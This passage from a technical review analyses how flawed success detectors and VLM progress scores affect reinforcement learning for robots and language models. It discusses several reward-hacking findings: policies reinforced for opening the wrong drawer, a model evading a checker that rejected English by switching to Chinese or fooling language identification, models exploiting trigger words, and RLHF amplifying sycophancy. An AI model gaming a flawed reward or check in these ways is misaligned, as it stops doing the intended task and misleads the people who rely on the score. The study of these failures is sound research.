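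For example, a robot might pull a drawer hard and jam it permanently at a progress score of 0.9 on step 20, or slowly clear an obstruction and open the drawer fully on step 100. If all the progress in each case comes on that one step and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted return is 0.74 for the jammed drawer and 0.37 for the open one.

### Potential-based shaping

A small correction to the payment for changes removes this preference for dead ends, as long as the robot also receives a correct reward for the task itself. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, called the score a *potential* and added the following reward to each step from state s to state s′:

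F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The only difference from a plain change is the factor γ in front of the new score. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both multiplied by the same power of γ, so only the first and last scores remain. If the developer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the discounted sum of F is −Φ(s₀). This sum depends only on where the robot started, so adding F changes the total reward for every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

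The potential can be any function, even a very inaccurate one. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward, apart from rescaling, has this guarantee unless the developer knows more about the environment.

For example, the shaping rewards cancel in a three-step episode where progress goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.9, the third step ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. The rewards are 0.495, 0.391 and −0.9, and their discounted sum is exactly zero. The last reward is −0.9 because the final potential is set to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this is necessary because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so any potential added at the last step would never be subtracted.

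If the third step completes the task, a success reward of 1 brings the step's total reward to 0.1. If the episode runs out of time instead, the total stays at −0.9. The difference is 1, as it would be without shaping.

It is easy to leave the final potential at its actual value by mistake, and doing so can change the best policy. In the risky pull example, suppose the pull has a 40% chance of success, success earns a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. If the robot keeps its final score, holding still earns 0.9 and pulling earns 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8, so holding still is better. If the final potential is set to zero, pulling is better by 0.4.

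Two extensions make the guarantee usable with VLM scores. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on everything the robot has seen so far, which matters because a VLM often judges a whole video rather than just the current frame. The guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, so a developer can keep improving the reward model.

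The guarantee covers only the total shaping reward around a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in the loop can still earn positive shaping rewards. An algorithm that has seen only part of the loop may therefore explore it for a while, even though the complete loop yields no net gain.

### When progress is the only reward

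Potential-based shaping does not change which policy is best under the robot's other rewards. Without another reward, if the final potential is zero, every policy that starts from the same state earns the same total, so a robot that does nothing does as well as one that opens the drawer. If the developer instead keeps the final score so that totals differ, the progress score, with all its errors, becomes the objective.

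The same limit applies when the success reward comes from a VLM. *Robo-Dopamine* adds the shaping term to an automated success reward, which removes the incentive to stay in high-scoring states. The guarantee protects training from errors in the progress score but not from errors in the detector's verdict, so if the detector accepts the wrong drawer, shaping preserves the policy that opens it.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested how much this protection helps when the success reward is correct. They used small VLMs to judge which of two images was closer to the goal, then trained a scoring model on those judgments. One group of simulated robots received the model's score directly at every step, and another received it as a potential. Both groups also received the simulator's own success reward.

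Using the VLM's output directly as reward and using it as a potential helped about equally on a window task and a microwave task. On three other tasks (pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch), direct reward interfered with learning and could lead to worse final policies, whereas using the output as a potential sped up learning. Episodes in these experiments always ran to their full length, so the robots could not gain reward by delaying the end. Müller and Kudenko attribute the harm from direct reward to wrong answers from the VLM.

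Learning with the potential was robust to poor answers from the VLM. On two tasks where the VLM did no better than always choosing the same image, adding the potential still worked slightly better than the success reward alone, while using the VLM's output directly as the reward worked worse. Müller and Kudenko also replaced the VLM's answers with correct ones and flipped a share of them. Learning became clearly faster starting at 60% accuracy. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the robot still learned to open a door because the simulator always signaled correctly when the door was open.

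Yong and colleagues limit the damage from a wrong progress score by using it only at the start of training. For the first 200,000 of 20 to 50 million steps, VLLR's progress reward trains only the *value function*, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come. The algorithm uses these predictions to calculate whether an action turned out better than expected. After the first 200,000 steps, training no longer uses the VLM, and the robot learns from the simulator's success signal, along with a small reward for confident actions in the full version.

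In tests without the confidence reward, this brief use of progress raised success from 65% to 68% when the robot had to find and fetch an object, from 85% to 87% when it had to find a named kind of object, and from 80% to 89% when the instruction described what the object was for. A measure that also counts speed rose by 6 to 10 points on each task. Keeping the phase short also avoids querying a VLM at every step of the full training run, which would be prohibitively slow.

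### A cost per step until the detector fires

On a real robot there is no simulator to supply the success signal. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues therefore used Robometer for both parts of the reward. They trained a robot arm to lift a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table, starting from a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time. Each step costs 1, and the robot receives Robometer's predicted progress p, between 0 and 1, on top:

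r = p − 1 on every step before detected success

r = p on the step where Robometer detects success

The episode ends when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6, or after 240 steps. This differs slightly from the last row of the table above, because the step that ends the episode carries no penalty. The hovering robot still receives −8, but the one that finishes receives 1 instead of 0. Every earlier step gives a reward of zero or less, with a smaller penalty when progress is high, so the robot gains by finishing soon.

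A false detection does more harm under this schedule than it would as a simple bonus, because it also cancels all the remaining penalties. Suppose a robot has progress 0.3 at step 20 of 100. If it stays there until time runs out, it receives 80 × −0.7 = −56. If it makes steady progress and finishes in 30 more steps, it receives about −9. But if the detector wrongly fires at the next step, the robot receives +0.3, even if the progress score is still correct, so fooling the detector immediately yields more reward than doing the task.

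A missed detection does much less harm. If the drawer is open and the progress score is 1, each extra step gives a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, so the robot loses only the final reward of 1. The loss grows if the progress score is also too low, or if the robot shuts the drawer again while it waits.

When each step carries a penalty, a robot can gain from anything that ends the episode early, just as it can from a false detection. If a collision triggered an emergency stop and the developer gave no penalty for it, a robot with little chance of finishing could avoid many step penalties by colliding. A developer who uses a step penalty therefore has to penalize such endings separately or deduct the penalties for the remaining steps.

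After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes on the robot, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% of 20 test attempts. With RoboReward, where a grade of 5 out of 5 ended the episode, the success rate was 55%. During training, RoboReward correctly detected 6 successes and made 45 false detections, some of them when the arm moved the wrong object. Robometer correctly detected 18 successes and made no false detections. The experiment shows how much this schedule depends on an accurate detector. Both reward models were used with a step cost, so the experiment does not show whether a step cost works better than other schedules.

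The team extended the method to a task with two stages, putting corn in a pot and then putting on the lid. Each step has a base reward of −2 in the first stage and −1 in the second, except the step that completes the task. Adding the progress score brings the reward to between −2 and −1 before the corn is in the pot and between −1 and 0 afterwards. A step in the second stage therefore never earns less than a step in the first, even when the progress score is wrong.

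Robometer also decided when the robot could move on to the next stage, and success rose from 20% to 70%. With RoboReward, success stayed at 20%. The arm often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often graded this 5 out of 5, which started the second stage. In tests after training, the arm still dropped corn in various parts of the dish rack.

### Paying failed attempts once

Potential-based shaping cannot help GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt fails. If all attempts start from the same state, shaping adds the same constant to each attempt's total reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when the final potential is zero and success is the only other reward, all attempts that miss the goal have the same total. It therefore keeps non-zero final potentials to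 try to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, make a similar trade. They pay once per episode, with 1 for a success and a smaller progress reward for a failure. The simulator decides which attempts succeeded. Their progress measure comes not from a VLM but from V-JEPA 2, a model trained to represent and predict video. The calculation has four steps:

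1. V-JEPA 2 turns the video of each attempt into a vector.
2. The algorithm groups the successful attempts in the current batch into clusters, so that different ways of doing the task remain separate.
3. For each failed attempt, it measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre and compares this with the average distance among the failures.
4. It converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for smaller distances, and multiplies it by 0.8.

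A failure at the average distance gets about 0.4, and no failure can reach 0.8. Because the score is relative, failures still average about 0.4 when all of them are near misses. The batch's average reward therefore rises mainly when more attempts succeed, which weakens the incentive to settle for near misses. However, the better failures within a batch can still receive positive advantages.

The method also needs some successes to compare with. Fei and colleagues started from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, which succeeded 49% of the time on average and 17% on the longest tasks. After SRPO training, average success was 99%. SRPO learned faster than GRPO with a plain success reward, especially on the long tasks.

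They tried multipliers other than 0.8 to test how much reward a failure should earn. A multiplier of 0, which leaves only the success verdict, gave the worst result. Performance rose at 0.3 and 0.5 and peaked at 0.8. At 1.0, where the best failures earn almost as much as a success, performance was worse than at 0.8 but still better than at 0.5. In this setting, with correct verdicts, adding progress clearly helped, but the size of the gap between a good failure and a success also mattered. Liu and colleagues also mix the two signals.

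Fei and colleagues also compared three ways of measuring progress, on 700 successful and 300 failed recordings. One compared the pixels of each frame with those of the final frame. The others compared vectors from ImageBind, a general-purpose model for images and other data, and from V-JEPA 2. On successful recordings, progress rose on 50% of steps with pixels, 84% with ImageBind and 99% with V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA 2 was also the best at separating successes from failures.

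These figures probably overstate how well the two vector methods work. To score a successful recording, the team compared longer and longer portions of the video with the complete video. A longer portion resembles the whole more closely, so the calculation itself partly causes the curve to rise. The team had also selected successful recordings with steady progress and no dropped objects, which leaves out the hardest cases to score.

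The training runs are better evidence. The policy learned very slowly with the pixel measure. With ImageBind it learned faster at first but stopped improving at a success rate of around 85%, and with V-JEPA 2 it reached a higher rate. The quality of the progress measure therefore affected the final policy even though the simulator identified every success correctly. This is consistent with the theory, because SRPO's rewards for failed episodes are not potential-based and their errors are not guaranteed to cancel.

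For real robots, Fei and colleagues trained on recordings instead. To calculate each step's advantage, they took its change in progress, subtracted the average change over all recordings, and divided the result by the standard deviation. If the recordings mostly show robots making progress, the average change is positive, so a step where progress stays at 0.9 gets a negative advantage. Across five tasks, this raised the success rates of two pretrained policies by an average of 67% and 87% over ordinary imitation.

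## Why false positives and false negatives do different damage

When SRPO trained policies in simulation, the simulator determined which attempts had succeeded. A VLM used for this instead will reward some failures and miss some successes. Lee and colleagues expect that rewarding a failure can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while under-rewarding a success can weaken the learning signal. The harm from each error depends on how often the policy succeeds and, above all, on whether the detector makes the same mistake every time.

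### When success is rare

Suppose a robot opens the drawer in 1% of its attempts and a developer can choose between two detectors. The table shows how each would classify 10,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed.

| | Lenient detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 5% | 0.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Successes rewarded | 90 | 60 |
| Failures rewarded | 495 | 20 |
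| Precision | 15% | 75% |
| Attempts per reward | 17 | 125 |

The lenient detector has the higher J, but during training it gives more than five false rewards for each true one, because the robot fails 99 times for every success and the detector's FPR is 5%. It would look much better on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures, where 95% of the attempts it accepted would be real successes.

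The strict detector avoids most of these false rewards, but it rarely gives any reward. If GRPO trains on groups of eight attempts, 94% of the groups contain no reward under the strict detector and so give the policy no learning signal, compared with 62% under the lenient detector. In 31% of all groups, however, the lenient detector rewards only failures, so every positive advantage goes to an attempt that did not open the drawer. With the strict detector this happens in 1.5% of groups.

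False negatives do most of their damage in this early phase. With a perfect detector, the robot needs 100 attempts on average to earn a reward for a success, compared with 167 at a TPR of 60% and 333 at a TPR of 30%. If each attempt takes a minute, the average wait is under two hours with the perfect detector and about five and a half hours at a TPR of 30%. The delay shrinks as the policy improves. At a success rate of 50%, even a detector with a TPR of 30% rewards a success about every seven attempts.

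A missed success also does some direct harm. If a group of eight contains two successes and the detector accepts only one, the other gets an advantage of −0.35, the same as each of the six failures. The algorithm then makes the actions that opened the drawer less likely.

### When the errors are random

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (January 2026) worked out what such errors do over a whole training run. They assume that the errors are random. Every success has the same chance of a reward, TPR, and every failure has the same chance, FPR, whatever the policy did in that attempt. If s is the success rate, the average reward q is

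q = s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR = FPR + J·s

The standard deviation of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantages are therefore

success: (TPR − q) / σ = J(1 − s) / σ

failure: (FPR − q) / σ = −J·s / σ

The average advantage of a success exceeds that of a failure by J/σ, where J is the TPR minus the FPR and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. If a detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and the policy succeeds 20% of the time, the fraction of attempts rewarded, q, is 0.26 and σ is 0.44. Successes then have an average advantage of +1.46 and failures −0.36. The detector rewards some failures, but training still makes failures less likely overall.

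To turn the gap into a speed of learning, Rad and colleagues treat the policy as a choice between succeeding and failing, with one adjustable parameter. The success rate then changes as

ds/dt = η (J / σ) [s(1 − s)]²

where η is the learning rate. Since σ and the squared term are never negative, the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, the success rate rises towards 100%. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it falls towards zero. The squared term makes learning slow when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds. As long as J is positive, the errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

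Raising FPR by ten points lowers J exactly as much as lowering TPR by ten points, so in the theory both errors have the same effect on direction. They affect speed differently because they change σ differently. With 1% success, the gap J/σ is 10 for a perfect detector, 6.7 for the strict detector and 3.6 for the lenient one, whose many false rewards add variance. By this measure, the strict detector trains the policy faster than the lenient one despite its lower J.

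That order reverses in small groups, because the formula assumes groups so large that some attempt always earns a reward. In groups of eight, counting the many that earn no reward, the average gap is about 1.9 for the lenient detector and 1.5 for the strict one. So if the errors are random, a detector that gives 85% of its rewards to failures can still be the better choice, because it is 18 times as likely to reward a given success as a given failure, and the false rewards cancel out over enough attempts.

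Rad and colleagues tested the theory on programming tasks, where unit tests gave nearly correct verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO in groups of eight, and randomly flipped the verdicts at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate validation problems. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting.

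| J | FPR | Successes missed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results follow the sign of J. Part of the collapse in the last row may instead come from the length limit, since a failing model can write answers that exceed it, and those automatically scored zero.

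In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives do more damage than false negatives, as the formula predicts. At about 13% success, J/σ is 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 when they are all false positives. Groups of eight narrow the difference but don't reverse it. Rad and colleagues explain the result by how fast the last failures disappear late in training, but that part of their theory implies that false negatives should do more damage. In that theory, the failure rate shrinks as 1/t² without false negatives but only as 1/t with them, where t is training time. The models also still failed about 85% of the problems, so they were far from that phase.

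The experiment also does not show whether noisy training eventually catches up. After 1,410 training steps, the runs with a J of 0.3 were still 5 to 6 points behind the runs with correct verdicts.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses with a different kind of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and rewarded it for the share of unit tests that each program passed. Each time a problem came up, they inverted every test result for the whole group of 16 attempts with probability p. Late in training, the average validation score was 0.890 with correct results. It was within 1 point of that for p up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These losses are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, the best score fell by 30 points.

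Inverting all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If A is an attempt's correct advantage, its average advantage under this noise is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

The FPR and the share of missed successes both equal p, so the factor 1 − 2p equals J. At p = 30%, the signal keeps its direction but is 40% as strong.

A VLM that judges attempts one at a time would not usually get every attempt in a group wrong. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they inverted whole groups and 0.900 without errors. The 0.864 comes from only two runs, but it suggests that training with a robot's success detector would tolerate errors less well than the whole-group result implies.

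### When the policy can repeat the error

A real detector's errors are usually systematic. If a camera angle hides which drawer moved, the detector will accept the wrong drawer every time the robot opens it. The policy can then learn to open the wrong drawer, because doing so is consistently rewarded.

Suppose a detector accepts every success and every attempt that opens the wrong drawer, and rejects all other failures. The policy initially succeeds in 17% of attempts and opens the wrong drawer in 14%, close to the rates for one of Luo and colleagues' starting policies. For simplicity, assume training increases both rates by the same factor.

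| Stage | Right drawer | Wrong drawer | Other failures | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Midway | 38% | 32% | 30% | 51% | 0.49 |
| End | 55% | 45% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Before training, the detector looks good, with a J of 0.83. As training removes other kinds of failure, opening the wrong drawer accounts for a growing share of the rest, so J falls even though the detector has not changed. By the end, every attempt earns a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy keeps opening the wrong drawer 45% of the time. If the detector had instead accepted a random 17% of all failures, J would have stayed at 0.83 and the success rate could have risen to 100%.

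A few random false negatives turn this plateau into a decline. If the detector also misses 10% of successes, J starts at 0.73 and falls to −0.1 once opening the wrong drawer is the only remaining failure. The policy is then rewarded every time it opens the wrong drawer but only 90% of the time when it opens the right one, so training moves it away from the task.

A policy that adapts to a repeatable false positive moves to a kind of failure, but one that adapts to a repeatable false negative moves to another kind of success. For example, if the detector recognises a drawer opened by gripping the handle but never one opened by hooking a finger behind it, training favours gripping, and the robot still opens the drawer. A repeatable false negative does lasting damage only if the detector rejects every way of succeeding that the policy is likely to try.

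In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding specific errors to a correct checker. They trained two language models to add long decimal numbers. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with the unaltered checker.

| Error built into the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Flips verdicts at random | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
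| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | Long delay, then improvement |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse to almost zero |

At first, the checker that rejected English also rejected nearly every correct answer. One model got around this by answering in Chinese, and the other inserted repeated words that made the language-identification software misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues point out that such workarounds are not always possible. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model can learn nothing in that subject.

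A checker that accepts close answers resembles a success detector that accepts near misses. By about step 50, nearly all the remaining wrong answers were close enough to earn a reward, so the false positive rate was almost 100% and the model had little left to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range so that it lay entirely above or below the right answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, probably because the rewards pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating. A detector that accepts a drawer opened slightly too little is also one-sided, because a robot that opens the drawer further has succeeded.

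The two trigger words had such different results because answers that began with "Certainly" mostly contained correct reasoning, while to include "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference as the average advantage that a correct checker would have given to answers containing a trigger. In a larger set of trigger phrases, those with a negative average advantage led to collapse if they were common. Rare ones became rarer and did no harm, because the correct part of the reward discouraged them before the false part could reinforce them. So a detector's worst mistakes may not matter if the policy rarely makes the corresponding failure at the start, but a robot that already opens the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts doesn't have that protection.

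When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker on one training step in ten, learning was delayed but no longer plateaued. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse. For a robot without ground-truth rewards, a person would have to supply the correct verdicts.

These results come from language models doing maths, but reports from robots fit the same pattern. Luo and colleagues found that learned rewards increased both successes and wrong-object failures, while a ground-truth reward increased only successes. Some of RoboReward's false detections in the bowl experiment by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues were also of this kind. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots using only a video-language model's estimates of progress as reward, distinguishes two ways this training fails. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, it mostly failed because the robot found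 behaviours that raised its estimated progress without doing the task. The project's own model more often recognised the failures but gave rewards too flat or noisy to learn from.

Another robot experiment used a success detector to end commands rather than to train a policy. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a VLM gives a robot a series of short commands and moves on when the detector reports that one is complete. Random errors at a rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives hurt performance drastically because the robot moved on too early, while false negatives had a moderate effect. The harm from false negatives may be understated, according to the paper, because the simulated detector could correct a miss at the next check, while a real one may keep missing the same success for a long time.

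### An early test with agents in games

The claim that false positives do more harm comes from work on agents in simulated worlds. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari adventure; Minigrid, a grid world where the agent follows a series of instructions; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. The agents received the game's own sparse reward plus a reward from a CLIP-type model, which measured how similar their recent behaviour was to the current instruction.

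Adding a reward from a vision-language model (VLM) made the agents worse. In Minigrid, agents scored 24.9 with only the game's reward, but 12.4 and 19.4 with the two VLM rewards. Maps of where the rewards occurred showed many false positives. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received reward for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores also stayed high when Huang and colleagues played a recording backwards or added "do not" to the instruction.

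Huang and colleagues compared the two errors directly by replacing the VLM with a simulated reward that had access to the game's internal state. One version randomly removed a set percentage of the true rewards for subgoals. The other kept the true rewards but added a one-off reward of 0.1, a tenth of a true reward, to the same percentage of irrelevant states. The agents with false positives ended with lower scores.

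The experiment shows that small false rewards in fixed states can do a lot of harm, but it doesn't compare equal amounts of error. Suppose a game has 10 subgoals and 1,000 irrelevant states. A 10% error rate removes one true reward, worth 1, but adds 100 false ones, worth 10 in total. The false rewards also stayed in the same states, so an agent could learn to collect them. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the type of error from the effects of its amount and repeatability.

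Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They treat the VLM's reward as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of how much reward the best policy could still collect from state s. A heuristic is pessimistic if it never makes a state look better than the best available action can justify:

max over actions of [r + γ · expected h(next state)] ≥ h(s)

Earlier theory gives an upper limit on how much reward an agent loses by following a pessimistic heuristic h, meaning one that is never higher than the value the best next action leads to. False negatives only lower h, so the limit still holds, according to Huang and colleagues. A single false positive can break this condition. If h is 0.9 after the robot opens the wrong drawer, but the best next action leads to a value of only 0.3, h is too high and the limit no longer applies.

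An error that breaks the guarantee does not always do more harm than one that preserves it. A heuristic of zero everywhere is completely pessimistic and gives the agent no help, but it does no damage in these games because the agent can still learn from the game's own correct reward. When a VLM's verdict is the only reward, a detector that misses every success leaves the robot with nothing to learn from. The argument therefore applies best where the VLM supplements a reliable reward, and less well to a real robot without one. Huang and colleagues also note that they tested only instructions that come in a fixed sequence, and that they lack a rigorous proof for reward models that judge a whole history instead of the current state, including one of the two they used.

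The proposed remedy, BiMI, accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. It replaces the graded similarity reward with a single reward of 1 when the similarity passes a strict threshold. It then subtracts an amount that grows with how often the VLM has been detecting that instruction, on the assumption that a signal that fires constantly is probably wrong. The table gives the scores for Pixl2R, one of the two VLM rewards. The exploration reward is separate and rewards the agent for seeing new things.

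| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R, graded | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, single binary reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Full BiMI and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the Minigrid score compared with the graded reward, and in Montezuma's Revenge it worked much better together with exploration than either did alone. In Crafter, it lowered the score by 15% with one VLM reward and 12% with the other. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for frequent signals. A Crafter agent has to repeatedly drink and do other survival tasks, so BiMI reduced the reward for behaviour the agent needed. Without this penalty, the binary reward improved on the graded one in Crafter with both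 VLM rewards.

BiMI looks weaker when compared with agents that had no VLM reward. In Crafter, every version with a VLM reward scored well below an agent trained on the game's reward alone. In Minigrid, BiMI with exploration was only slightly better than exploration by itself. The VLM clearly helped only in Montezuma's Revenge. BiMI makes the reward binary, gives it only once and raises the threshold for giving it, so some of the improvement may come from the reward schedule rather than from fewer false positives.

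### Evidence against a general rule

A 2026 experiment by Plesner and colleagues appears at first to support the preference for precision. They trained the same coding model with 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates, varying each rate separately between 5% and 50%. The best score was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped.

Plesner and colleagues explain why this difference is meaningless. Their program made two random decisions for each group of attempts. If only the false-negative decision came up, the program marked every test in the group as failed. If only the false-positive decision came up, it marked every test as passed. In both cases all attempts earned the same reward, so every advantage was zero. When both decisions came up, the program inverted all the results. Swapping the two rates therefore leaves the distribution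 of advantages unchanged, apart from a small complication with badly formatted answers. The gap between 0.896 and 0.878 comes from single training runs and is almost certainly due to chance.

The sweep could not have detected a difference in harm between false positives and false negatives, so it does not show whether they are equally harmful. It does show that the false positive rate and true positive rate are not enough to predict how training will turn out. Detectors with the same two rates can hide the differences between attempts, reverse them or leave them intact, depending on which attempts the errors affect together.

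In the same work, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. We would expect reward to rise as performance fell if the trained model was learning to trigger repeatable false positives. The experiment can't confirm this, because there was only one run per judge and precision also falls when the trained model gets worse.

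The best evidence that repeatable false positives can be nearly harmless comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang studied errors already present in MBPP, a widely used set of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them every time. Zhang trained one set of models on rewards from these original tests and another on rewards from an extended set with about 105 tests per problem, keeping everything else the same. Zhang fixed the main analyses in advance.

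After 400 training steps, the models trained on the extended tests had a success rate on 292 new problems 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained on the weak tests. The 90% interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, well within the 1.5-point loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable. The weak tests gave 8.37 points more reward on the training problems, without a matching difference in ability on new problems.

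Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as errors in the extended tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extended ones, so those programs received all the positive advantage.

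Even so, the false positives' share of the rewards stayed flat during training. It also did not grow in runs of 800 steps with two other models, although the test on one of these was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs differed from one another. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models were already making and did not teach them to exploit the tests.

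The theory of random errors also predicts no takeover when J is positive, but it can't fully explain this result because these errors were repeatable. A likely reason for the lack of takeover is that each error was specific to one task. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem doesn't help on the other 249, so no single bad habit earned reward across the training set. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, writing "python" earned a reward on every problem. Opening the wrong drawer is closer to that case if the robot trains on one drawer task, because the same mistake earns a reward in every episode.

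The damage measured also depends on which tasks the test uses. Zhang tested the models on new problems, where a bad solution to an old problem does no harm. On the training tasks that a check had flagged as weakly tested, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, against 2% on the other tasks. For a robot that will keep opening the drawer it trained on, the equivalent of that 46% failure rate matters.

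Zhang's check for weak tests needed no training. It sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This count predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A robot developer could similarly record failures of the starting policy and have a person review those that the detector accepts. That would reveal an accepted failure as common as the wrong drawer, but it could miss a rare one that becomes more common later. In work by Egashira and colleagues, some rare trigger phrases became more common when they tended to accompany correct answers.

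## Which behaviours become more common under a flawed score

A success detector either accepts a failure or rejects it, so a developer can list the failures it accepts. A graded score gives nearly every failure some credit, so the developer has to work out how much credit makes a failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues propose a rule for predicting this using only the initial policy's episodes and their scores. They tested it on the drawer task and a cube-stacking task, and made most of their predictions before training.

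### How training reweights episodes

The rule starts from a standard version of the training problem, in which the policy should earn a high reward without moving too far from the initial policy π₀. The algorithm maximises

E_π[r(τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where τ is a whole episode, r(τ) is its reward and E_π is the average over episodes from the new policy π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀), is the average of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] over the same episodes. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of diverging, so a large β means weak optimisation and a small β means strong optimisation.

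The best policy under this objective is

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π* and solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(τ) = β log[π*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* is the unique best policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a similar proof, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the same solution for language models.

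If one episode scores d higher than another, this rule multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(d/β). Only differences between scores matter, so adding 0.5 to every score changes nothing. The rule cannot produce behaviour that the initial policy never shows, although real training can. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the rule an idealised form of reinforcement learning with this penalty, and Luo and colleagues treat it as a first approximation to their main training runs.

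To predict outcomes, they sort episodes into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. If an outcome c has an initial share p₀(c), its new share is

p(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over episodes with that outcome and M is the average over all episodes. When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all episodes) / β]

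An outcome becomes more common when its mean reward is above the average for all episodes. A failure can therefore become more common even if it scores lower than a success.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition for chatbots that agree with a user's false belief. They tested it by generating several answers to each question and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers increased agreement when agreeing answers had the higher average score, and reduced it when correcting answers did.

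### Two outcomes that grow together

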